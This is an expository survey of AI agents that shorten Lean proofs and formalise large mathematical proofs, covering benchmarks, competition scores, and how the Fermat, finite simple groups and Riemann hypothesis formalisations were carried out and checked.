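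Because models have trouble with long contexts, Gu and colleagues shortened the olympiad proofs one lemma at a time (problem 1 has 80 lemmas and theorems). For each lemma, they showed the model only the statements of the other lemmas it relied on. The kernel makes this division safe. But the system had to keep every lemma's statement, so it could not merge two lemmas or drop one that a better argument wouldn't need. Dividing the proofs this way may therefore explain some of the weaker results on them. Each olympiad problem took about 3,000 hours of GPU time.

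### Repairing failed attempts

Gu and colleagues tried to repair shortened proofs that failed to compile by giving the error messages to Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a larger model trained to prove theorems, and asking for corrections. It repaired 62% of the failed attempts on miniF2F and 17% of those on PutnamBench, but most of the repaired proofs were longer than the ones the system was trying to shorten. Even after the linter had trimmed them, only 4.8% of the repaired miniF2F proofs and 1.8% of the PutnamBench ones were shorter than the best proof already found.

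A likely reason is that Goedel-Prover-V2 had also written the long originals, and a prover trained for correctness will tend to fill gaps in the same long-winded style. Making another 64 attempts from the best proof so far worked slightly better than repair, with an average length of 1,095 tokens on PutnamBench compared with 1,107 for repair. Each repair also took considerably longer than a new attempt.

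This shows that a repair model can undo the shortening if its task doesn't include keeping the proof short. Error messages could still help shorten proofs.

### Lean Refactor and planning

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, use general-purpose models without any further training and supply the expertise separately. Their system has a bank of 9,237 strategies, which a model extracted from more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs. Each entry explains when and how to apply the strategy and gives an example. It also records the strategy's typical effect on compile time and the Lean versions it works with. The system then goes through these stages:

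1. Retrieval: software cuts the proof into segments of several sizes and looks up strategies that suit each one.
2. Planning: the model reads the proof, the strategies and the history of earlier attempts, then writes a series of steps. Each step applies to one segment or to the whole proof.
3. Rewriting: the same model carries out one step, and Lean checks the result.
4. Debugging: if the check fails, the model uses the error messages to repair the proof without departing from the plan.

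If the new proof compiles and is shorter, it replaces the old one and the planner revises its plan. In the main experiments, each proof had a budget of 30 calls to Gemini 3 Flash. To find out which parts mattered, Lu and colleagues removed them in turn. The table gives the average reduction in length on the two competition sets and on *Analysis*, a Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook:

| Version | miniF2F | PutnamBench | *Analysis* |
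| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Full system | 88.40% | 70.38% | 33.54% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 83.72% | 59.41% | 24.46% |
| No strategies | 83.44% | 62.03% | 26.54% |
| No planner | 79.75% | 41.15% | 17.22% |
| No planner or strategies | 79.37% | 37.02% | 12.10% |

Without the planner, performance fell by 9 points on miniF2F and by 29 on PutnamBench, where the proofs are over four times as long. Lu and colleagues report that without a planner, long proofs overwhelmed the agent and it got stuck in debugging loops. The strategies helped more when a planner ordered them. Random strategies did worse than none on PutnamBench and *Analysis*, so the benefit came from choosing suitable strategies and not just from a longer prompt.

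The full system also did better than ProofOptimizer on the same PutnamBench proofs (70.38% compared with 57.2%). But it used 30 calls to a large commercial model, while ProofOptimizer used 2,432 attempts by a small one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

The comparison with Claude Code is fairer because both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had the same dollar budget. With access to the Lean compiler, Claude Code shortened PutnamBench proofs by 33.71% and *Analysis* by 7.86%. When it could also look up the strategies, it shortened them by 34.91% and 10.05%. Lean Refactor shortened them by 51.35% and 21.09%, but by only 36.89% and 10.88% without its planner and strategies. Those last results are about the same as Claude Code's, so most of Lean Refactor's lead seems to come from the planner.

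In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a system that turns parts of long proofs into separate lemmas. They found that designing the lemmas and running Lean in a single context overloaded the agent.

A proof can also become shorter by using more library lemmas, as the second version of `swap` does. Lu and colleagues checked whether this explained their results. Depending on the benchmark, 42% to 67% of the shortened proofs used fewer lemmas and definitions than before. The researchers take this as evidence that the logic had become simpler. That seems right for those proofs, but the other 33% to 58% used as many or more.

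A short proof can still be slow to compile, because a single command can start a long automatic search, such as trying every possible value of a number. When Lu and colleagues selected strategies only by how well they matched the proof, miniF2F proofs compiled 1.46 seconds faster on average, yet the average proof took about twice as long as its original. The two averages can disagree because a few quick proofs became many times slower. For example, if one proof drops from 20 seconds to 10 and another rises from 1 second to 4, the average saving is 3.5 seconds, but the average proof takes 125% longer. When they gave priority to strategies that had previously reduced compile time, the average proof took 30% less time than its original, with no retraining.

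### Proofs that break in later versions of Lean

Lean and its main library, Mathlib, change almost every week. Developers rename lemmas and alter how commands behave, so a valid proof may stop compiling although the theorem is still true. To test how robust shortened proofs are to such updates, Lu and colleagues took 194 miniF2F proofs for Lean 4.19.0 and compiled them in later versions without any changes. These are the numbers that still worked:

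| Lean version | Lean Refactor | ProofOptimizer | Original proofs |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 4.20.1 | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| 4.22.0 | 189 | 188 | 187 |
| 4.26.0 | 168 | 162 | 141 |
| 4.29.0 | 166 | 161 | 140 |

By the last version, 28% of the original proofs had broken, compared with 14% of Lean Refactor's. On PutnamBench, however, the original proofs survived better than either set of shortened ones, so shortening a proof doesn't reliably make it more robust. Perhaps the results are mixed because a shorter proof names fewer lemmas that could change but may rely more on automatic commands, whose behaviour can also change.

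Lu and colleagues also tried using only strategies known to work in the target Lean version. This gave the largest reductions in four of six combinations of model and version, 1.4 to 2.8 points more than the system without strategies. It did not help consistently for the oldest version, 4.14.0, for which few strategies qualified.

### UnderPar and the Lean Refactor Arena

A more direct way to get proofs that work in several versions of Lean is to compile every candidate in all of them. Delta Lab AI's *Lean Refactor Arena*, a competition held in late 2026, rewards this. Its 60 theorems, which already have proofs, come from five Lean libraries and PutnamBench. The organisers ask for theorems that have long proofs, preferably slow to compile, and the same statement in several versions of Lean. According to *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026), 59 of the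 60 problems list more than one version.

The score for each problem is

S = (L + H + C) / 3,

where L is the percentage reduction in length and C is the percentage of the other listed versions in which the proof compiles. H is the percentage reduction in heartbeats, Lean's own count of the work it does to process a proof. A proof that fails in its default version scores zero. An untouched proof scores (0 + 0 + 100) / 3, or 33.3.

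A very short proof can score poorly under the formula. Suppose replacing a long proof with the two tokens `by grind` triples the heartbeats. L is then close to 100, but H is −200, so the score is about zero, and the original would have been better.

*UnderPar* (Chen, 2026) describes an entry that starts with eight kinds of rule-based edits. The system keeps an edit only if Lean accepts the proof and the score rises. Before the system called a model, these edits raised the average score on 47 problems from 33.2, almost exactly the score of an untouched proof, to 39.8. That increase corresponds to cutting both the length and the heartbeats by roughly 10%.

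Three agents running Claude Opus 5.5 then proposed patches. A patch had to compile in every listed version and improve the score. The model budget was $3 per problem. Each message contained only information the model had not yet received, and the earlier text was cached at a lower price. This cut the input billed at the full rate from 5,793 to 175 tokens per call.

UnderPar's final proofs were 74.04% shorter on average and needed 80.08% fewer heartbeats. They compiled in every listed version, for a combined score of 84.71. Of the 60 proofs, 47 came from one run and 13 from earlier runs, each within its own $3 budget.

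Under the same budget, Rao and colleagues scored 87.88, with reductions of 80.24% in length and 83.39% in heartbeats. They attribute much of their result to fast checking. Compiling a whole file from scratch took about four and a half minutes in the case they timed. Their software processes everything above the theorem once, then tests each new proof in that environment, with a median time of 5.7 seconds per test. This let the agent test 13,429 proofs, 55% of which compiled. A separate program compiled the complete file again before submission. Using a half-price service doubled the number of turns the agent could take and raised the score by about one point.

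These results suggest that ProofOptimizer's trouble with long PutnamBench proofs came mostly from its small model. The Arena's ten PutnamBench proofs range from 1,084 to 5,464 tokens, and Rao and colleagues shortened them by 96% on average. But the longest proof in the Arena has only 5,538 tokens, less than a sixth of Seed-Prover's longest, and each entry changes the proof of a single theorem. The competition therefore doesn't test whether an agent can reorganise hundreds of lemmas, which shortening the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would require.

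### When accepting only improvements stalls

All these systems replace the current proof only when they find a better one. A failed attempt therefore leaves the best proof unchanged, which prevents the gradual damage that Laban and colleagues saw when models repeatedly rewrote documents. But some shorter proofs are hard to reach by small steps, because the first steps make the proof longer.

Suppose that a proof contains the same 40-token argument in three places. Stating it once as a local lemma takes 45 tokens, and each use of the lemma takes five:

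| Steps completed | Length compared with the original |
| --- | ---: |
| Add the lemma | +45 |
| Replace the first copy | +10 |
| Replace the second copy | −25 |
| Replace the third copy | −60 |

A system that checks the length after every step rejects the first of the four changes, so it never shortens the proof. If a model makes all four changes in one rewrite, the same rule accepts the result. The system therefore needs to be able to propose a large enough change in one go.

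Rule-based programs generally can't do this. On the Arena's 15 warm-up problems, Rao and colleagues' rule-based optimiser alone raised the score from 33.33 to 43.68, while their agent reached about 92. The agent cut one 294-line Putnam proof from 1,754 tokens to 27. The problem was a case of a general theorem in Mathlib, so the new proof needed only that theorem and a little arithmetic to apply it, much like citing `Nat.add_comm` for `swap`.

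Rules also add little once a model has finished shortening the proofs. They raised Rao and colleagues' final score by 0.07 points. Milikic and colleagues, who won the Arena's track for open models, gained 0.11 points from a final clean-up, which brought their score to 82.18 by their own measurement.

Models can also get stuck on one proof structure. In the runs by Rao and colleagues, the structure of the final proof was usually in place after four to eight turns, and 61% of all candidates were near-copies of the best proof so far. Yet forcing the agent to try different structures lowered the score by 1.2 points, and restarting the search also lowered it. Both changes used turns that the agent could have spent on refinement, so the results show that exploration was a poor use of a $3 budget, but not that the agent had found the shortest proofs. Rao and colleagues think that further large reductions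 in length would need differently structured proofs. *LeanRefiner* tries to shorten proofs both ways, by restructuring the whole theorem and by editing small fragments.

Dividing the work between a planner and a worker lowered Rao and colleagues' result by 2.5 points, although planning had been the most valuable part of Lean Refactor. The most likely explanation is the difference in models. Lu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which needed help to organise a long proof, whereas the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol could apparently do this without it. The systems also differ in tools and budgets, and nobody appears to have tested the same planner with both generations of models.

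## Formalising long proofs lemma by lemma: Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Formalisation starts from mathematics written for people, whereas proof shortening starts from working Lean code. Mathematicians skip steps that readers can fill in and cite earlier results without reproving them. Lean requires every step, plus a proof of any cited result missing from its library, so the output is much longer than the source. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long. The Lean version that Claude wrote in August 2026 has about 13 million lines, or roughly 100,000 per page of the original.

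At 12 tokens a line, that is 156 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 156 times. No model could have reread the earlier parts of this proof while writing the later ones. Rereading them was unnecessary because anyone can use a proved theorem without knowing how the proof works.

### What a statement guarantees

A program function also has a short description that other code relies on, namely its type, but a type guarantees much less than a theorem's statement does. Here are two of the guesthouse functions in Lean, leaving out the room:

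```lean
def book (day nights : Nat) : Nat × Nat :=
  (day, day + nights)

def cost (stay : Nat × Nat) (rate : Nat) : Nat :=
  (stay.2 - stay.1) * rate

theorem cost_book (day nights rate : Nat) :
    cost (book day nights) rate = nights * rate := by
  simp only [cost, book, Nat.add_sub_cancel_left]
```

The type of `book` shows that it takes two numbers and returns a pair of numbers. A faulty version that returned the last night of the stay instead of the day of departure would have the same type. Rust's types would also specify who owns the booking, but not what its end day means. The theorem `cost_book` rules out this error by guaranteeing that a stay costs the number of nights times the rate. With the faulty `book`, the theorem would be false, so Lean would reject any attempt to prove it.

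If somebody replaces the proof of `cost_book` with a better one, nothing that cites the theorem has to change. But the definitions of `book` and `cost` determine what the theorem means. A team dividing up a formalisation therefore has to agree on definitions and statements, but not on proofs.

### Lemmas of at most 300 lines

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised parts of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a system trained on limited data will perform on new data. People planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas sized to what Claude Opus 4.5 could handle, and the model wrote the Lean. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced about 30,000 lines of Lean.

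Their main rule was that the agent should be able to finish each lemma within one context window, without compaction. In their experience, output quality fell when Opus 4.5 wrote more than about 300 new lines in a turn, so they aimed for lemmas no longer than that. Three hundred lines is about 3,600 tokens, less than 2% of that model's 200,000-token window, so the limit was not due to a lack of space. The figure is a working estimate for one model, not an experimental result.

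Small lemmas also let the agent retry a failed proof without touching the rest, and people could check their statements quickly. But each lemma needed a good description. With loose instructions that didn't name the relevant existing lemmas, the first attempt failed about 70% of the time. A structured description, with the exact statement, the relevant lemmas and a step-by-step plan, reduced this to about 15%. Retrying with an unchanged description almost never worked. In one case, the researchers had to revise the description three times before Claude could complete the proof.

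Claude also tended to abandon a proof when Lean reported many errors. The researchers told it to change the proof only if it was confident the proof was wrong, and otherwise to fix the errors one by one. They say this instruction improved the results more than anything else they tried.

Good instructions don't help if the lemma is false. Claude missed three false statements in several rounds of its own checks. It kept leaving a `sorry` in the proof and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person found a counterexample. The researchers now recheck the statement when a `sorry` persists.

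### One agent proves, another splits

In that project, people decided where to divide the proofs. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a second agent in *FORMATHEORIA*. Their source was the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built, and the classification lists them all.

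FormaTheoria first has an agent translate a theorem's statement from a book or paper into Lean. A procedure called the prover then works on it:

1. A proving agent tries to prove the current statement, which it may not alter.
2. If it succeeds, it returns to the larger statement that this one was meant to support.
3. If the statement is too hard, a splitting agent proposes simpler helper lemmas and chooses which one to try next.
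4. If the statement looks false or otherwise unprovable, the prover marks it as a dead end and goes back to find another way to split the larger one.

Suppose the target is that n(n+1) is always even. The splitting agent might first propose the lemma "n is even", which would imply the target but is false when n is 1. The proving agent rejects it, and the splitting agent tries "either n or n+1 is even". This is true and easy to prove, and the target follows from it.

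The prover records the statements in a dependency graph, along with dead ends so that later sessions don't repeat them. When a session grows too long and the system compacts it, the graph and the agent's place in it stay in the context. The longest session lasted 9.17 days and went through 606 compactions, or about one every 22 minutes.

When the source turns out to rely on a theorem from another book, FormaTheoria formalises that theorem and restarts the interrupted proof. People supplied three books at the start, and the system found another 12 books and papers that it needed. These 12 accounted for almost two-thirds of the pages it consulted.

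In about seven months, Nie and colleagues produced more than 994,000 lines covering several major parts of the classification. One of the last theorems, Bender–Suzuki, depends on 30,298 of the project's definitions and theorems. Half of these rest on at most two layers of the project's own results, but the longest chain of dependencies has 458 steps. Extra agents can prove separate lemmas at the same time, but they can't do much to speed up a chain in which each step needs the one before it. In a test on another theorem, running up to ten provers at once reduced the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3 but used 46% more tokens.

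A further test qualifies the advice to keep contexts short. The system proved 21 theorems from one section of a book, both in a single continuing session and in a new session for each theorem. The continuing session took 17.3 hours instead of 23.6 and used 18% fewer tokens, because the agent didn't have to relearn the section's notation and assumptions every time. Fresh contexts can therefore take more time and tokens when neighbouring lemmas share background that isn't fully included in their statements, but the test covered only one section and used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show that long sessions are generally better.

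### Mistakes in the statements and in the books

Dividing a proof by its statements works only if the statements are right. In one case, the translating agent put a theorem's conclusion among its assumptions, which is like proving "if x is even, then x is even". The proving agent proved it at once. The error became apparent only when a later proof needed the theorem and couldn't use it, because satisfying the assumptions would have required proving the conclusion first.

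FormaTheoria therefore has a reviewing agent compare each Lean statement with the original text. In a pilot test with ten statements, six were correct without review. Seven were correct when the reviewer could only accept or reject, and nine when it also explained what was wrong. With a checklist based on earlier mistakes, all ten were correct. Ten statements are too few to measure the error rate precisely, but the pattern makes sense, since a rejection without an explanation doesn't tell the translator what to fix.

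Some statements were already wrong in the books. One German textbook stated a theorem with two divisibility conditions and put a factor in the wrong one. The prover found counterexamples and reported the problem, and a person worked out the correct version. If the agents had assumed the published theorem, they would have built on a false statement.

The Lean code is also much longer than an earlier human formalisation of one of the same results, the odd order theorem. The earlier version has 40,549 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, compared with 626,021 in Lean. The ratio of about 15 exaggerates the difference in the proofs, because Rocq's library already contained much of the group theory and its proof language is more concise. Nie and colleagues also suspect that their agents wrote many helper lemmas that a person would have merged.

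### The whole classification in 24 days

In October 2026 Axiom Math released a formal proof of the entire classification. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the formal proof has about 43.1 million lines.

That is roughly 2,900 lines a page. The two main books that Nie and colleagues used averaged about 1,450 and 3,560, so the three figures are fairly close. The Fermat proof probably has so many more lines a page because its 129 pages cite most of the mathematics they need, while the 15,000 pages contain much more of it.

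Unlike FormaTheoria, which discovered what it needed as it went along, Axiom's agents started with a blueprint. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, publishes this blueprint, which draws on 139 books and papers and has 108 milestones. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the work was split further into about 380 tasks. On average, each task would have produced about 113,000 lines, or 1.4 million tokens, which is more than a current context window can hold, so the agents must have divided the tasks again.

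The blueprint also did not list everything in advance. The finished project cites 715 papers and books, about five times as many as the blueprint does, although the two counts may have been made differently.

According to 虎嗅网, the agents found 34 major errors in the published arguments. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification relies. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to one of the proof's key claims. Axiom's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, and filled the gap with a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work.

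Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Later parts of the classification use only the theorem, so they didn't need repair.

### A shared graph for many agents

Two months before Axiom's release, a small team at Anthropic had set Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a human project to formalise it in Lean, funded until 2029.

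The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate (standard code that software generates), come from these attempts. The run succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI agents formalise mathematics together.

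Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that agents get in each other's way when they fill in `sorry` placeholders in shared files. Several agents may edit the same file, and Lean has to recompile every file that depends on a changed one, even if only a proof has changed. Prove2Me therefore stores each statement separately from its proofs. Each theorem has a "card" with a formal statement that ends in `sorry` and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can edit the statement after publication. An agent submits a proof as a separate file, and the platform accepts it if it proves exactly the statement on the card.

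A proof can also cite cards that nobody has proved yet. Here is the earlier example about even numbers in roughly this form:

```lean
import Mathlib
import Theorems.even_or_next    -- still unproved

theorem solution (n : Nat) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  cases even_or_next n with
  | inl h => exact h.mul_right _
  | inr h => exact h.mul_left _
```

The card `even_or_next` states that either n or n+1 is even. The file contains no `sorry` of its own, but its theorem depends on that card. Another agent can prove `even_or_next` without opening this file, and the platform then marks both theorems as proved. Agents can keep dividing theorems this way until every piece is small enough to prove directly.

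Anthropic credits the platform with three improvements:

- The dependency graph of statements showed the agents what to prove next. It kept the state of the project outside any one agent's memory and let many agents work in parallel.
- Separate files for statements and proofs made Lean faster and reduced the computing power it needed.
- Agents could search the descriptions in ordinary language for results they could reuse, which led to a simpler proof.

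The failed attempts make this more convincing than a success alone would, but Anthropic did not report testing the three features separately, and the agents' other software also changed. An independent test would also be useful, because Tianyi Peng, who started the run, leads the university group that built Prove2Me.

Smaller projects suggest that this approach doesn't require a large company's budget. On the Prove2Me platform, six agents formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines over 13 days, using subscriptions that cost about $400. An earlier team used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computing to formalise another textbook in 130,000 lines. Chen and colleagues caution that the books, the models and the ways of counting cost all differ, so one can't tell from this comparison how much the platform saved.

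### Eleven days on Fermat

The run lasted from 7 August 2026 to the evening of 17 August. It used dozens of agents running an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. For example, Peng asked for an important theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur to be finished soon.

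The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. It assumes that Fermat's equation has a solution and uses the solution to build an elliptic curve, a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. Wiles's work shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then shows that another modular form of a very simple type would have to exist. No such form exists, so the solution can't exist either.

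According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the run's second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They proved the last open statement at 10 pm on day 11. Within seconds, the status of every theorem that still depended on it, including Fermat's, changed to "proved".

The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems that the agents proved. It also contains about 533,000 helper lemmas, or 18 per theorem, which exist only inside the proof files. The average theorem takes about 440 lines, including its helpers and boilerplate. That is only somewhat more than the 300-line limit in the learning theory project, but some proofs were far longer. On day 10, the platform accepted a 7,300-line proof the first time an agent submitted it. The agent may have written and tested it over many turns, so the limit on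 what a model can write well in one turn may have risen less than the proof's length suggests.

The run used about six billion output tokens. If a line averages 12 tokens, the agents wrote about 38 tokens for each token in the finished proof. The rest were used for reasoning, checking, messages and failed attempts.

The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that night. They expected another step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mainly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. These errors did little harm to the division of work, since the graph's record of which statements are still open doesn't depend on time estimates.

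### Finding false statements before proving them

Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false lemma, so one could not have made the final theorem falsely appear proved. But agents could have spent days trying to prove a false lemma, or writing proofs that depended on it. So other agents usually checked a new statement before anyone worked on it.

They often did this by calculating an example. On day 2, an agent reviewing part of Mazur's theorem worked through the algebra by hand and substituted two points into the equation of a curve to confirm that they lay on it. On day 11, one reviewer approved a lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. A second agent calculated that case and found it was a counterexample, before anyone had started on a proof.

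About an hour and a half before the end of the run, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The lemma cancelled a multiplication from both sides of an equation, which isn't always valid. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 1 and 7 both give 2 when doubled, because 14 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found this kind of mistake and decided to post a correction.

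On day 9, agents found that a statement supporting one branch of the proof was false. They replaced it and proved the whole branch in under three hours.

Prove2Me also lets agents disprove a doubtful statement by formally proving its negation. In a smaller project that Chen and colleagues describe, one agent built a proof on an unproved theorem, and a second agent disproved that theorem. The first agent then added the missing condition and completed the proof.

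Intermediate statements didn't have to match the literature exactly. The agents proved special cases of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems because the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed nothing more. If a special case had been too narrow, the proof that relied on it would have failed. People had to get only the final statement right, which is short and uses only elementary arithmetic. FormaTheoria needs stricter review because it is also meant to provide faithful versions of the intermediate theorems.

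The platform's "proved" mark meant only that a proof was valid if the statements it cited were true. Two theorems could both be marked "proved" while relying on each other, which would establish neither. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later, it built them together as one Lean project, which would have failed if a `sorry` or an extra assumption had remained anywhere. Independent software then checked the proof and its final statement.

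### A complete proof that is hard to maintain

Buzzard praised the result as evidence that automatically formalised mathematics is now robust enough for others to build on. He is clearly right in one sense, because later theorems in the run relied on thousands of earlier ones. But the code is fragile. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare it with Buzzard's project, and Claude reported serious problems.

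When the team moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs, even though 31% of the proof's size is code meant to keep the files' surroundings stable. Many files also raise Lean's limit on computation, in some cases to 2,000 times the default. Building the whole proof takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine.

The proof files also contain a lot of duplication. About two in five of their theorem statements repeat one from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all their lines are exact copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This happened because the agents proved each card in isolation, which also allowed so many of them to work at once. They could search the card descriptions, but the helper lemmas inside the proof files had no cards, so an agent that needed a small fact would often have found it easier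 to prove it again.

The proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, which would not accept it in its present form. More than 900 files exceed the library's limit of 1,500 lines. The team removed all comments from the published code because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with project management. Theorems in Mathlib should also be general enough for many people to reuse, whereas this proof contains the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. Contributors must understand everything they submit, including anything an AI wrote, and nobody could realistically understand 13 million lines.

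Claude suggested that people could instead use parts of the proof as a guide when writing new code for Mathlib. The most useful parts would be definitions and basic results that the library lacks, such as those about modular curves. Somebody would still have to choose the right level of generality and state each result once.

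## The Riemann hypothesis: checking 17 million lines and rewriting them as 76,000

When Claude formalised Wiles's 30-year-old proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents had a written argument to follow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 was new, and he published it only as Lean code. The Lean community certified it the next day, although nobody could have read it in that time. Four days later Luke Sernau, another Anthropic researcher, and several colleagues released a rewritten version about 200 times shorter.

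### A proof released only as code

The zeta function, written ζ, is defined for every complex number s except 1. Where the real part of s is greater than 1, it equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it from there to the rest of the complex plane. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Those other zeros determine how far the distribution of prime numbers strays from its average. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part ½. Alpöge's release also proves the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to ζ and are used to study primes in patterns, such as those ending in 7.

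*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. The first step uses analysis to show that this bound rules out any zero with real part greater than ½. The second step uses symmetry: a zero with real part between 0 and ½ would have a mirror image with real part greater than ½, so the bound rules it out too.

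Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports an analysis in which the final argument used only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools for that argument, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. The full code is about seven times as long as Mathlib, and only one file contains comments.

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, or about 99 lines a file. The longest chain in which each file relies on the one before it has only 203 files, so a computer with many processors can compile hundreds of files at once.

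Alpöge at first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long in ordinary mathematical writing. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that number a joke and put the real figure at 60,000, which is still far too long for anyone to referee.

### The lines a person has to read

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about a Lean proof. Does the formal statement express the theorem that mathematicians have in mind? Can Lean compile all the files? Is the theorem they prove really the one stated? Could the proof be getting through only because of a kernel bug? Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the community's checks correspond to these questions.

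Software can't settle whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles this statement but would never accept a proof of it, so a mistake of this kind does limited harm.

A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose somebody stated the Riemann hypothesis only for numbers with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that ζ has no zeros there, so the statement would be trivially true, and a short proof of it would pass every kernel.

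The release avoids most of this risk by using a definition that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it. In slightly different notation, the definition is:

```lean
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if ζ(z) = 0, and z is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of z is ½. Without the condition on trivial zeros, −2 would be a counterexample.

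Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the condition z ≠ 1. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction assigns one. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis lacked the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and that version would have been false. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

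The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions are Alpöge's own, so they needed a fresh reading. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland proves in Lean that this restriction is necessary, because some L-functions have zeros with real part 0.

A reader has only 24 lines to examine, including the list of axioms, but those lines use names such as `riemannZeta`, whose meaning depends on many other definitions in Mathlib. The reader is trusting the experts who reviewed those definitions over several years.

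Other large proofs lack this advantage. Xena estimates that the statement of Axiom's classification of finite simple groups depends for its meaning on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones, and he considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that they are correct. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, but weaker evidence that they don't make it too easy to prove.

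### Compiling the code and matching the statement

A successful compilation shows that the archive has no missing files and that Lean can process every proof in it without an error, but compiling a proof this large can take more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13-million-line Fermat proof, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also used a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because Lean files can run other code while compiling and could in theory delete the user's files. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann release within a day.

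Compilation alone can mislead. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, presents seven tiny Lean files that all build without errors, although six have a deliberate flaw, such as an apparent proof that 2 + 2 = 5:

- Listing the axioms exposes two of the files, which assume what they should prove.
- One file skips the kernel during the build. Running the finished proof through a kernel again exposes it.
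- Three files use misleading definitions or types. Every kernel accepts them, so a person has to read the definitions.

The Riemann release passed the automatic versions of these tests. Its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files when Sutherland rechecked them (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

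That still leaves a way to prove the wrong theorem. The community had vetted Mathlib's definition, but somewhere in 17 million lines the release could have given the same name another meaning. Here is an invented example:

```lean
namespace Hidden

def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

Inside the section called `Hidden`, the name refers to a new definition that amounts to "true is true", so the proof takes one word even though the last line looks right. Nobody could check the whole release by eye for tricks like this, or for accidental name clashes with the same effect.

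The community therefore wrote a short file, called the challenge, that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems with `sorry` in place of each proof. A tool called Comparator checked that the release proves exactly those statements and that the definitions they use also match. In the invented example, the comparison would fail because one definition leads to `True` and the other to a claim about ζ. A second, independently written tool confirmed Comparator's result for all five theorems.

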